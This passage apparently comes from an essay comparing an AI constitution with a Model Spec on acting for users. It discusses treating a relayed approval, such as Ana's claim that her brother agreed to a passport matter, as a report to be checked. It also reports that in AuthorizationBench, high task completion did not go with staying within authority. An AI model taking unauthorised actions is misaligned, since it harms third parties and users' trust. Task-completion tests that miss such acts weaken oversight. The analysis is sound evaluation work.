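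The constitution also tells Claude not to deceive or harm third parties on a user's behalf, while the Model Spec restricts requests for other people's private information. One of the constitution's rules for groups of agents would help with the passport. When an agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved, and check it when the consequences are serious. The same should apply to Ana's assurance that her brother has agreed.

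A model may not follow a written policy, and a test of whether it completes its tasks can easily miss unauthorised acts. In AuthorizationBench, the combinations of model and software that completed the most tasks were no more likely than the others to stay within their authority.
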